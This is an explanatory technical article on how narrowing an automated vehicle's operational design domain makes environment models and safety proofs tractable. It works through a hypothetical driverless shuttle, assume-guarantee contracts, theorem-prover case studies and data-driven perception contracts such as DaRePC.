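# Restricting Operational Design Domains to Make Environment Models Tractable

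## What is an operational design domain, and what does an environment model have to contain?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated system. The term comes from driving automation, where the conditions might be dry motorways or a single bus route in daylight. Engineers have since applied it to trains and ships, and *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) applies it to farm machinery.

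Automated vehicles need such limits because both their sensing and their driving depend on the surroundings. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* gives an example of each: cameras may work poorly when the sun is low, and water or ice on the road changes the stopping distance. In conditions where a developer cannot show that the vehicle drives itself safely, a person has to take over or the vehicle has to stop.

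A narrow domain can also help engineers prove that a vehicle is safe. A safety proof starts from an environment model, which describes the vehicle's surroundings and the other people and vehicles in them, and the proof holds only where that description is true. A narrower domain contains fewer conditions for the model to describe, so engineers are more likely to be able to write the model down and check it.

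Standards bodies and regulators have mostly copied their definition of an ODD from *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary of driving automation from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. *J3016* defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include the weather, the place, the time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road. One example in *J3016* is a driverless vehicle that stays on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along prescribed roads. A feature has only one ODD, however many variables go into it, and it works as designed only when every variable is within its limits. The truck is therefore outside its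 ODD after dark, even on a prescribed road. The manufacturer sets the limits, sometimes for commercial as well as technical reasons.

A hypothetical driverless shuttle runs on a fixed 3 km route through a town, from the railway station to the hospital, with nobody aboard who could take the wheel. Its developer lets it run in daylight, at up to 25 km/h, in dry weather or light rain, and it shares the street with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Low-speed shuttles on predefined urban routes do exist, and the *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards body for vehicle testing and simulation, contrasts them with motorway systems, whose operational design domain (ODD) may be a divided four-lane road in dry conditions only.

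### The operational domain, the ODD and the current operational domain

SAE International's definition of an ODD does not cover how the ODD relates to the wider world. Shakeri (2024) uses elementary set theory to define this relation in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*.

The building blocks are attributes, each with a range of possible values. Shakeri uses three: road type (motorway, regional or rural), presence of a pedestrian (true or false) and speed (a real number). The operational domain (OD) is the set of all combinations of values. If D₁ to Dₙ are the ranges of the n attributes, then

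OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Road type and pedestrians alone give 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. Adding speed makes the set infinite.

The ODD is a subset of the operational domain. Developers define it with a specification, which is a finite list of statements joined by "and". Shakeri's example has three statements: the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. The ODD contains every combination that makes all three true. If we ignore speed, one of the six combinations belongs to the ODD.

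The current operational domain is the single element of the operational domain that gives the attributes' values at the vehicle's current time and place. If someone walks onto the motorway, the element changes from (motorway, false) to (motorway, true) and the vehicle is outside its ODD, although nothing about the vehicle has changed. Monitoring an ODD means repeatedly testing whether the current element satisfies the specification.

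Shakeri thinks that confusing the operational domain with the ODD causes real trouble. Standards bodies publish "ODD taxonomies" that actually classify the operational domain, which is common to all vehicles, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes with its sensors and design. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for specifying ODDs, uses another term, target operational domain, for the real conditions where a vehicle will be deployed. ISO's committee concedes in the standard that no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in that domain.

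In Shakeri's notation, the shuttle's specification might require a position on the route, daylight, a speed of at most 25 km/h, and rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour (ISO's figure for light rain). This specification leaves a gap because it omits fog. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification that omits an attribute allows all of its values, so the shuttle may run in fog. Someone has to decide whether to use this assumption or a stricter one.

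Real conditions also come and go briefly, and an ODD defined as a set has no natural way to express that. SAE International does not count every brief change as an ODD exit. For example, a system that needs visible lane lines may continue across a short stretch where they have faded. ISO lets a manufacturer include a duration in the limit, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. Shakeri leaves such timing to future work.

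### What the environment model holds

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a design, as a procedure with three inputs. Engineers supply a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property they want, such as "the vehicle always keeps a minimum distance from other objects while moving". The procedure returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of events in which the property fails. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) has a compact notation for a yes:

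E, M ⊨ P

The proof shows that system M has property P in environment E. If something happens on the real street that E does not contain, the proof is still correct, but it does not apply to what happens next.

An environment model has to contain more than an ODD does. ISO distinguishes the ODD, which gives the operating conditions, from a scenario, which also describes how the traffic participants behave. "Pedestrians may be present" belongs in the ODD, but to support a proof, the environment model must also specify how fast they can walk and whether they might turn.

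*6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) provides a scheme for the physical part of the model. Its six layers are the first six rows below, filled in for the shuttle. Scholtes and colleagues deliberately restrict their layers to what an observer could see, which leaves out expected behaviour, so the seventh row adds it.

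| Part of the model | What it must include for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, gradients and junctions along the 3 km; permanent signs, markings and traffic lights |
| Roadside structures | Buildings, hedges, guardrails and street lamps, including those that hide people from the sensors |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks, temporary markings, a fallen tree |
| Dynamic objects | Cars (moving or parked), buses, cyclists, pedestrians, dogs, a ball |
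| Environmental conditions | Daylight and low sun, rain up to the limit, wind, a wet road |
| Digital information | The present state of the traffic lights, radio messages from other vehicles, mobile coverage |
| Behaviour of others | How fast people walk and cycle, how hard the car in front can brake, whether someone at the kerb may step out |

Some entries move between rows. For example, a falling tree is a dynamic object, but it becomes a temporary change once it lies across the road.

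The last row is the hardest to fill because it concerns what people might do. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets a minimum list of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) introduces the problem with the example of a driver passing a pedestrian. The driver could allow for a sudden sideways jump into the road or rely on experience of what pedestrians normally do. Human drivers make this choice without noticing, but the shuttle's engineers have to write it down.

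### Why an open road is too large to model

It may be impossible to list everything an environment model must contain. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could define all the relevant variables for an autonomous vehicle in rush-hour city traffic, let alone all the possible behaviours. One difficulty is that the number of elements in the scene varies. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) handles this with collections of no fixed size, so one state of the environment may contain three cyclists and the next thirty. The kinds of element vary too. Public roads have aggressive drivers, construction workers and unfamiliar robots, and *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) notes that an automated vehicle has to infer such actors' intentions from observation and motion alone.

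Even if engineers had a complete list, they would still have to check it. If twenty people are near the shuttle and each can do one of three things in the next second (stand still, walk along the pavement or step into the road), there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Over five seconds, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, a 48-digit number.

Verification tools need not check these one at a time, because engineers can group behaviours together and let each pedestrian go anywhere within reach. Such a model is over-approximate, meaning that it may contain more behaviour than the real world does. Seshia and colleagues point out that this works well for traditional targets of verification such as device drivers, where the border between system and environment is clear. On a street, they expect it to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. The shuttle at full speed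 covers almost seven metres a second. If anyone on the pavement may leap in front of it at any instant, ordinary braking is not enough, and the shuttle fails verification on every busy street. If the engineers rule the leap out, the shuttle may pass, but the model then omits a child who runs after a ball.

The shuttle's restrictions help with some of this. A survey team can measure 3 km of road and record every hedge and traffic light, and the limits on light and rain reduce the weather to a few ranges. But the rows for dynamic objects and behaviour hardly shrink, because the shuttle still meets whoever happens to be in the street. SAE International describes a much easier case, the airport shuttles and people movers that have run without drivers for decades. They follow a fixed course behind physical barriers that keep other traffic out. These barriers simplify the model far more than a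 fixed route alone does.

Hawkins warns that a detailed description of the operating environment can become "very large and intractable", but that a condition missing from it can be overlooked in the safety work and later emerge as an unanticipated hazard. Hawkins advises starting with a coarse description and adding detail only where it affects the vehicle.

### Assumptions, guarantees and contracts

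Every choice about what to leave out of the model is an assumption. Engineers state these assumptions in a contract, a pair (A, G) where A is an assumption about the environment and G is a guarantee about the system. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a valid environment as one that satisfies A and a valid implementation as one that satisfies A ⇒ G, meaning that G holds whenever A does.

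For the shuttle, A might be that rainfall stays below 2.5 mm per hour and that nobody enters the lane at more than 3 metres per second. G might be that the shuttle never hits a person while it is moving. If a sprinter enters the lane at 7 metres per second, the contract gives no guarantee, though the shuttle may well stop in time.

Showing that the shuttle satisfies A ⇒ G (if the assumptions A hold, so does the guarantee G) takes a mathematical proof, while finding out whether the street satisfies A takes observation. Narrowing the ODD adds conditions to A, so G has to hold in fewer situations. The formal rules of contracts make this precise.

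### Who acts when the domain ends

When conditions stop matching the ODD, a person or system must respond, and the response depends on the level of automation. SAE International defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises the system the whole time and carries on driving when it reaches a limit of its ODD. At Level 3, the system does all the driving inside its ODD. When it is about to reach a limit, it issues a request to intervene, and a person who did not have to supervise until then must take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. SAE International defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. The vehicle might stop in its lane, pull off the road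 or return to its depot. A Level 5 system has no ODD and can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could.

Because the shuttle is a Level 4 vehicle, its own software has to stop it when the rain passes 2.5 mm per hour. Narrowing the domain depends on this ability. According to *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, an ODD can limit what a developer has to show about safety only if the system has ways of staying inside it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) accepts that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash but calls for a rethink of minimal risk conditions. A shuttle stopped in a narrow street, for instance, can block an ambulance behind it. SAE International also allows a vehicle to operate outside its ODD for a short time while it comes to a stop. The shuttle pulls over in the heavy rain that ended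 its normal service, so its engineers also need a model of heavy rain, at least for the length of that manoeuvre.

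## How does a narrower domain make a safety contract provable?

In *Contract-based Design* (2021), Phan-Minh, whose doctoral thesis covers automated parking and traffic control, treats a contract's assumption A and guarantee G as sets of behaviours. A behaviour is an endless sequence of states, which records the vehicle and its surroundings at every step. For the shuttle, A contains the behaviours in which the street does what the engineers assumed, and G contains those in which the shuttle never hits a person while moving. The shuttle itself is a third set, M, of all the behaviours that can occur with that shuttle on the road. It meets the contract when

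M ∩ A ⊆ G

The formula means that in every behaviour that the shuttle makes possible and the assumption allows, the shuttle hits nobody while moving. It restates the condition A ⇒ G using sets.

Suppose the developer replaces A with a narrower assumption A′, so that A′ ⊆ A. Any shuttle that met the old contract also meets the new one, because M ∩ A′ ⊆ M ∩ A ⊆ G. But a shuttle can meet the new contract without meeting the old one. If a shuttle hits people only in fog, it fails a contract that allows fog, but the same shuttle meets a contract that rules fog out.

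The new contract is easier to meet because it is weaker. In contract theory, one contract refines another if every component that meets the first also meets the second, and the first allows every environment that the second allows. So (A, G) refines (A′, G). A proof that a shuttle is safe in all weathers also covers dry days, but a proof for dry days does not cover other weather. At the extreme, if A′ is so narrow that no behaviour satisfies it, M ∩ A′ is empty and every shuttle, even an unsafe one, meets the contract.

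### When the assumption fails

When A does not hold, the contract guarantees nothing. Phan-Minh calls this a void contract due to antecedent failure, where the antecedent is the "if" part of "if A, then G". The thesis gives the example of a car park run by robot valets. The contract assumes, among other things, that each valet can park and fetch cars at a certain speed, and it guarantees a maximum waiting time. If one car gets a flat tyre, its valet can no longer work at that speed. The assumption is then false, so the contract is satisfied even if all the other valets stop working.

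Engineers could widen the assumption A to allow for flat tyres, but the guarantee G would then have to hold in the worst case that A permits. The waiting time promised for the whole fleet would have to be long enough to cover one abnormally slow valet.

Another option is to write several contracts and combine them. One contract might require the shuttle to run its normal service in light rain without hitting anyone, and another might require it to pull over in heavy rain without hitting anyone. Phan-Minh shows that the ordinary way of combining them (contract conjunction) falls short because each contract's assumption has to hold for the whole behaviour. A trip that begins in light rain and ends in a downpour satisfies neither assumption, so the combined contract still gives no guarantee for it.

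Phan-Minh's remedy is a reactive contract, which lists the sequences of assumptions that may occur and the guarantee that goes with each stage. The shuttle's list would include "light rain, then heavy rain", and the second guarantee would apply as soon as the first assumption failed. The system must be able to tell which assumption now applies, so no two assumptions in the list may share a possible first state. A reactive contract therefore suits changes that engineers can foresee and sensors can detect. If something happens that is not on the list, the contract is void, as before.

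### Fewer cases to check

A restriction can shrink an environment model in three ways. It can remove variables, such as street lighting and headlight glare when a service runs only in daylight. It can tighten a bound, as a speed limit does. It can also exclude a class of agent, such as cyclists, which often shrinks the model the most because each cyclist adds a position, a speed and a set of possible next moves.

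Restricting several attributes multiplies the reductions in the number of cases to check. An environment with 20 attributes that can each take four values has 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. If restrictions leave only two values for each attribute, 2²⁰ remain, or about one million. A simulator that ran a thousand cases a second would need about 35 years for the first set and 17 minutes for the second. Removing ten of the attributes would have the same effect, since 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰.

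These counts matter less for a theorem prover than for methods that check cases one by one. A theorem prover works with symbols and inequalities, so one proof about a speed v can cover every speed in a range. A narrower domain still helps a theorem prover, because the claim may be false in the wider one.

### The shuttle's stopping distance

Imagine that the shuttle's developer has not yet chosen a speed limit and wants to prove that the shuttle can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 12 m ahead. If the shuttle travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate b, its stopping distance is

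d = vt + v²/(2b)

Suppose the reaction time is 0.5 s and the brakes can decelerate the vehicle at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed and surface | Stopping distance | Pedestrian at 12 m | Pedestrian at 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 23.0 m | Hit | Hit |
| 30 km/h, dry | 10.0 m | Safe | Hit |
| 30 km/h, wet | 12.8 m | Hit | Hit |
| 25 km/h, dry | 7.5 m | Safe | Safe |
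| 25 km/h, wet | 9.5 m | Safe | Hit |

The claim is false at 50 km/h, so no prover can prove it. A limit of 30 km/h makes it true on a dry road but not on a wet one, so the developer must also exclude rain. Alternatively, the developer can lower the limit to 25 km/h and keep light rain in the ODD, as was done for the shuttle here. One restriction can sometimes replace another, and the developer can choose whichever limits the service less.

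Two contracts, one allowing 30 km/h in dry weather and the other 25 km/h in dry weather or light rain, work when a pedestrian steps out at 12 m but fail at 8 m. The developer could exclude rain at 25 km/h too, but that leaves a margin of only half a metre, and somebody may step out closer than 8 m. At 25 km/h the shuttle covers 3.5 m before its brakes act.

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) point out in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* that no controller can guarantee safety if obstacles may appear directly in front of a moving car. The shuttle's contract therefore needs a clause in A such as "nobody steps into the lane less than 9.5 m ahead". The operator can enforce a speed limit or a ban on driving in heavy rain, but it cannot enforce this clause because it does not control the people on the pavement.

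### The risk that a proof leaves

Harm can occur while the assumption holds or while it does not, so

P(harm) = P(harm and A holds) + P(harm and A fails)

The last term cannot be larger than the probability that A fails at all. Hence

P(harm) ≤ P(harm and A holds) + P(A fails)

A proof that the shuttle meets its contract reduces the first term to zero if the real shuttle behaves like the M in the proof, but it does not change the second term.

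Suppose someone steps out less than 9.5 m ahead of the shuttle on one trip in 10,000, and that A can fail in no other way. The proof then shows that the shuttle hits someone on at most one trip in 10,000. The true rate is probably lower, since the pedestrian may jump back or the shuttle may already be slowing for a stop. But the bound is weak. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) gives a US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles driven, which is about one death per 40 million trips of 3 km. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts collisions and the other counts deaths, but a bound of one in 10,000 clearly cannot show that the shuttle is as safe as a human driver. Improving the bound would require evidence about the street or about what the shuttle does when A fails.

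A restriction's effect on the second term depends on whether the vehicle stays away from the excluded conditions. If the developer excludes heavy rain and the operator cancels trips when rain is forecast, A fails only in unexpected downpours. Excluding people who run into the road doesn't keep them off it, so A fails as often as they run out. Both exclusions make the proof easier, but the second may move most of the danger from the first term to the second.

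In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) build a safety argument on the same split. They start from a risk norm, the shortest acceptable average time between collisions with pedestrians. The norm is 100,000 hours for impacts below 10 km/h and rises to a billion hours for impacts above 40 km/h. They also assume an exposure, the average time between occasions when a pedestrian gets in the way, which is 1,000 hours on an urban road at 50 km/h. Dividing the exposure by the norm for impacts below 10 km/h gives 1,000/100,000 = 0.01, so at most one such occasion in a hundred may end in an impact that slow.

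Krook and colleagues then set the probability aside and call for a proof that no impact occurs if assumptions about sensing, planning, braking and pedestrians hold. The probability target is met if the sensing, planning and braking assumptions fail with a combined probability of at most 0.01. Engineers can check much of the sensing assumption, which bounds the error in a pedestrian's estimated position, against recorded drives before the rest of the car exists.

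I see two weaknesses in the scheme.

When an assumption fails, the proof gives no information about how hard the impact will be, so the strictest norm should apply. On the same road, that norm allows a failure on only one occasion in a million. The budget also includes no failure probability for the assumption that caps how fast pedestrians can move into the road. Krook and colleagues do not justify this assumption, but they acknowledge that someone must validate it for the roads the car will use.

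Their figures also show how an ODD can reduce risk without any proof. They assume that a pedestrian gets in the way of a car travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway once in ten million hours. Because such encounters are 10,000 times rarer than on the urban road, the car may fail in one in a hundred of them instead of one in a million, even for impacts above 40 km/h.

### Conditions that come to light during a proof

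Engineers discover some restrictions only when they try to construct the proof. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) studied a feature that drives a car within its lane at up to 100 km/h. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine digital decisions with continuous motion.

Splitting the software into two controllers makes the problem smaller. A nominal controller, which can be arbitrarily complex, requests an acceleration. A simple safety controller either passes the request on or brakes as hard as the car can. Only the safety controller needs a detailed proof, though the nominal controller must keep its requests within fixed limits.

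In the simplest of their five models, the safety controller compares the distance to the nearest point that the car must not pass with a minimal safe distance:

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

Here T is the longest time until the next decision, a is the greatest acceleration that the nominal controller may request, and b is the deceleration under full braking. The formula assumes that the car accelerates at a for all of T, then brakes at b. When a = 0, it gives the shuttle's stopping distance.

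The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. Here, the invariant is that the car can still stop in time, meaning that the remaining distance is at least v²/(2b). For all five models, KeYmaera X verified that the invariant holds at the start, remains true after each round of sensing, deciding and moving, and implies the guarantee.

Three things came to light along the way:

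- **Slopes.** The equations of motion apply only while the car's speed is zero or more. The proof therefore does not cover a car that slides backwards, and Selvaraj and colleagues conclude that the ODD must take account of steep roads with little grip. Someone who defined the ODD as "up to 100 km/h in Gothenburg during daytime", their own example of a first attempt, could easily have missed this.
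- **Warning distance.** The proof needs the car to learn of each obstacle while it can still stop. At 100 km/h, with the 5 m/s² of braking used in one of their simulations, that means at least 77 m away. If fog cuts the sensors' range below this, the developer has to exclude the fog or lower the speed.
- **An error in the design.** A less cautious model used the acceleration actually requested instead of the greatest one allowed. Its first formula went wrong when the car came to rest before the next decision. It treated the car as if it had begun to reverse, and so underestimated the distance needed.

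The study also shows how a tighter bound on other drivers' braking gives the car more room. If the car in front might stop instantly, the safety controller must treat that car's present position as the limit. If the engineers assume that it brakes at no more than some rate B from its speed u, the limit moves forward by u²/(2B). For a car at 100 km/h that brakes at no more than 8 m/s², this is an extra 48 m of usable road. However, A can then also fail if the car in front slows faster than B, for instance because it hits a stationary lorry.

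Selvaraj and colleagues say that the proofs are only as reliable as the models. The first model assumes that the car carries out every acceleration request exactly, but real cars respond with delays and disturbances.

### Assumptions that hide a faulty controller

An assumption can also make a proof succeed for the wrong reason. In their work on faulty controllers, Selvaraj and colleagues describe a car standing 1 m from an obstacle. The car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 3 m/s², and its controller makes a decision once a second. The controller is faulty because it checks only that the car will not pass the obstacle before the next decision. It approves an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². A second later, the car has moved 0.9 m and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 m to stop but has only 0.1 m left.

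KeYmaera X nevertheless proved this controller safe. The environment model assumed that obstacles are always far enough away for the car to stop. This sounds reasonable, because no controller could cope otherwise, but the model applied the assumption again at every decision. Once the car was going too fast to stop in time, the case in which the obstacle stayed where it was violated the assumption. The model therefore excluded that case and left only those in which the obstacle had moved out of the way.

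The fix is to require that a stationary obstacle may stay where it is in every state the invariant allows. With that condition added, the proof of the faulty controller fails. The in-lane models avoid this problem because their invariant already requires that the car can stop for the obstacle.

In a second example, the assumptions about the nominal controller are so strict that the car stays safe whatever the safety controller does. Engineers can detect this by deleting the safety controller from the model and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the original established nothing about that controller. This check is sensible whenever a new restriction makes a difficult proof easy.

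### Splitting the environment instead of excluding parts of it

*Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) makes the environment tractable by dividing driving into three kinds of local situation, while keeping motorways, junctions and overtaking in the model. In a road situation, the vehicle only has to deal with what is ahead in its lane. In a merging situation, it joins a road or lane where others have priority. In a crossing situation, its route crosses a junction. Even if a town has hundreds of junctions, the proof needs to cover only a few types.

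Each type has its own control policy. For merging and crossing, the vehicle first approaches in such a way that it can still stop, and goes ahead only when a clearance condition holds. At a yield sign, the condition is

V × t + B(V) ≤ D

where V is the speed limit on the main road, t is the time the vehicle needs to clear the junction, B(V) is the braking distance from speed V, and D is the distance of the approaching vehicle from the crossing point. If the limit is 50 km/h, clearing the junction takes 4 s and cars brake at 3.4 m/s², the approaching vehicle must be at least 84 m away. When the road looks empty, the policy assumes a vehicle at the speed limit just beyond the visible stretch. At a junction with a view of only 60 m, the vehicle in this example would therefore wait indefinitely.

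Bozga and Sifakis prove that if all vehicles start in a safe state, they never collide and always obey the traffic rules, however many there are. The proof gives each vehicle a free space, a stretch of its route within which it can always stop, and shows that no two free spaces ever overlap.

This result needs strong assumptions. Other vehicles must strictly observe the traffic rules, stay within their own free spaces and signal when they change lanes. In the proof, every vehicle follows the same set of policies. A separate perception module must supply a correct picture of the surroundings. Junctions must have stretches of plain road between them, speed limits must not rise on the approach to a junction, and the visible stretch of road must never shrink back towards the vehicle, as it might in a patch of fog.

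The only obstacles in the model are vehicles and traffic signals. Bozga and Sifakis exclude few kinds of road, but they leave out pedestrians entirely. To use their method for the shuttle, engineers would have to add a policy for pedestrians, and its proof would again need an assumption about how close to a moving shuttle a pedestrian might step out.

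## Can the safe domain be computed from the system instead of declared in advance?

Safety proofs for vehicles often assume that perception is correct or that its errors stay within a bound. On a real vehicle, perception often depends on a camera and a neural network, whose errors vary with light and weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts usually write the ODD early in development. An expert who writes "daylight" at that stage is predicting how well the network will perform in daylight.

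Engineers can also derive the ODD from the safety analysis instead of declaring it in advance. They work out how large an error the vehicle can tolerate, measure the network's errors in many conditions, and include only the conditions in which the errors are small enough. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that such methods could provide a "scientific basis" for specifying ODDs.

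### Perception contracts

No one can check a perception network on every possible image. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calculates that a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, can take about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ different values. It is also impossible to define in pixels what a lane looks like in every light. Hsieh therefore treats the camera and the network as one unit that estimates a position. Engineers can compare that estimate with the true position and state the error in metres.

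A perception contract bounds this error. For each true state x of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, the contract M gives a set M(x) of estimates that perception may return. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) require the contract to have two properties. Conformance means that the actual estimate falls within M(x) for every state and every environmental condition under consideration. Correctness means that the vehicle meets its safety requirement even if perception returns the worst estimate in M(x).

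Loosening the contract makes conformance easier but correctness harder. Suppose the driverless shuttle brakes fully as soon as it estimates that a pedestrian in its lane is 12 m away. At 25 km/h on a wet road, it needs 9.5 m to stop. If the contract allows the estimate to be up to 2 m too long, the pedestrian is at least 10 m away when the shuttle reacts, so the shuttle stops in time. If the contract allows 3 m, the pedestrian may be only 9 m away, and correctness fails. But when the sun is low, the cameras' error may exceed 2 m. The developer then has to improve the cameras, slow the shuttle down or exclude low sun from the ODD.

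When both properties hold, the real vehicle is safe. Li and colleagues prove this one time step at a time. They compute the set of states the vehicle could reach if perception could return any estimate the contract allows. If the vehicle is in this set, conformance guarantees that its real estimate is within M(x), so its next state is also in the set. Correctness means that every state in the set is safe.

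### The DaRePC algorithm

Li and colleagues wrote an algorithm, DaRePC, that looks for a contract and a safe range of conditions together. The user supplies a set of starting states, a range of environmental conditions, a safety requirement, and one nominal condition in which the vehicle succeeds from at least one starting state. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws random pairs of a state and an environmental condition, and runs the real perception software on each pair.
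2. It fits a contract to the results. A regression gives the centre of M(x), which may differ from the true state because perception can be biased. A quantile regression then gives a radius that takes in the desired share of the estimates.
3. It computes the states that the vehicle could reach under this contract, erring on the side of too many.
4. It compares these states with the requirement. If they always stay inside, this group of starting states passes. If at some moment they all lie outside, the algorithm stops and reports a counterexample. If only some lie outside, it splits the starting states in two, shrinks the range of conditions around the nominal one, and learns a new contract.

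In the shrinking step, the algorithm removes conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth. It also needs to split the starting states, because a large group of them reaches many states even when perception is good.

The number of samples depends on how closely the measured conformance has to match the true one:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the most that the true conformance may fall below the measured conformance, and δ is the permitted probability of a larger shortfall. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, n = 6.908/0.0002, or about 34,500 samples. To establish 90% conformance, at least 91% of the samples must then fall within the contract. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples, but dividing δ by ten adds only about 11,500.

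The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which strictly applies only if engineers fix the contract before they draw the samples. DaRePC fits the contract to the same samples it then counts, so the measured share may be slightly too high. Counting a fresh set of samples instead would avoid this problem.

Li and colleagues also prove that DaRePC always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, assuming full conformance, a vehicle that meets or breaks the requirement by some margin, and contracts that converge to the network's actual estimates as the conditions shrink towards the nominal one. In a test of this last assumption with 80,000 samples, the contract after six rounds of shrinking lay inside the one after three rounds, which lay inside the original. DaRePC does not recheck starting states that passed under an earlier contract, so its proof covers them only if the later contracts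 lie inside the earlier ones.

### An aircraft in changing light and a drone in fog

Li and colleagues tried DaRePC on a prototype that uses a camera to land an aircraft at airports without expensive landing instruments. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The planned approach starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m above the ground, and descends at 3°. To meet the safety requirement, the aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, and it has to abandon the landing if it leaves them. The experiment ran the actual perception code with a simulated aircraft.

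They varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun to the runway. They also applied DaRePC to a drone flying through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of their laboratory, where they varied fog and ambient light. Because the drone's perception was very sensitive to these conditions, they set a much lower target for conformance.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone course |
|---|---|---|
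| Conditions searched | Ambient light 0.2 to 1.2; sun angle −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6° to 34°) | Fog 0 (clear) to 1 (heavy); ambient light −1 (dark) to 0 (bright) |
| Nominal condition | Light 1.0, sun angle 0 | Fog 0, light 0 |
| Conformance target | 90% | 70% |
| Samples needed | About 34,500 (40,000 used) | 5,756 |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
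| Conformance during the safe test runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs inside the computed domain | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs outside it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

Both computed domains separate safe conditions from unsafe ones fairly well, but the tests are small. At 95% confidence, 30 safe runs out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as nearly 10%, and 20 out of 20 with a rate as high as about 14%. Two of the ten landings outside the domain also succeeded. DaRePC removes conditions it cannot prove safe, and some are harmless.

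The drone's domain is a simple ball-like region around clear air and bright light, while the aircraft's is less regular. DaRePC removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, as a human expert might have done. It also removed a region where ambient light is close to nominal, between 0.95 and 1.1, and the sun angle is 0.25 to 0.4 radians (14° to 23°), because glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find points on it. Perception works reliably at the same sun angles when ambient light is much dimmer, between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun compensates for the low ambient light.

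A specification that limits ambient light and sun angle separately cannot describe this domain. Allowing ambient light from 0.6 to 1.15 at every sun angle would include the conditions with glare, while excluding sun angles from 14° to 23° would also exclude the dim conditions in which the sun helps.

The result also depends on where the aircraft starts. The landing figures in the table are for approaches that start within a 4 m range of heights and a 10 m range of distances. When Li and colleagues widened these ranges to 40 m and 30 m, DaRePC returned a counterexample after splitting the starting states five times and shrinking the conditions eight times. All 30 simulations from the counterexample violated the requirement. An ODD for this aircraft would therefore have to limit where the approach starts as well as the light.

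### What the proof covers

The safety proof requires every estimate to fall within the contract, but the landing data support only the claim that at least 90% do. Hsieh acknowledges that proving that the model covers the real environment is often intractable, so engineers check it by sampling and attach a probability to the result.

The 30 test landings produced roughly 30,000 estimates, and about 410 of them fell outside the contract, an average of about 14 per landing. Unless these were concentrated in a few landings, the proof does not strictly apply to most of the landings. All 30 landings were still safe, and only one left the computed set of reachable states, probably because one bad estimate moves the aircraft very little before better ones arrive.

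Gaps in conformance did more harm in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), a study of simulated cruise control. It combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with real neural networks it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, it hit the car in front or left its lane.

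Miao and colleagues then used perception contracts in reverse. For each estimate, another network gives a set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller responds to the riskiest one. This correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened them by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state sometimes lay outside the set, which is a failure of conformance. On separate test data, conformance was 91.2%, about the same as for the landing contract.

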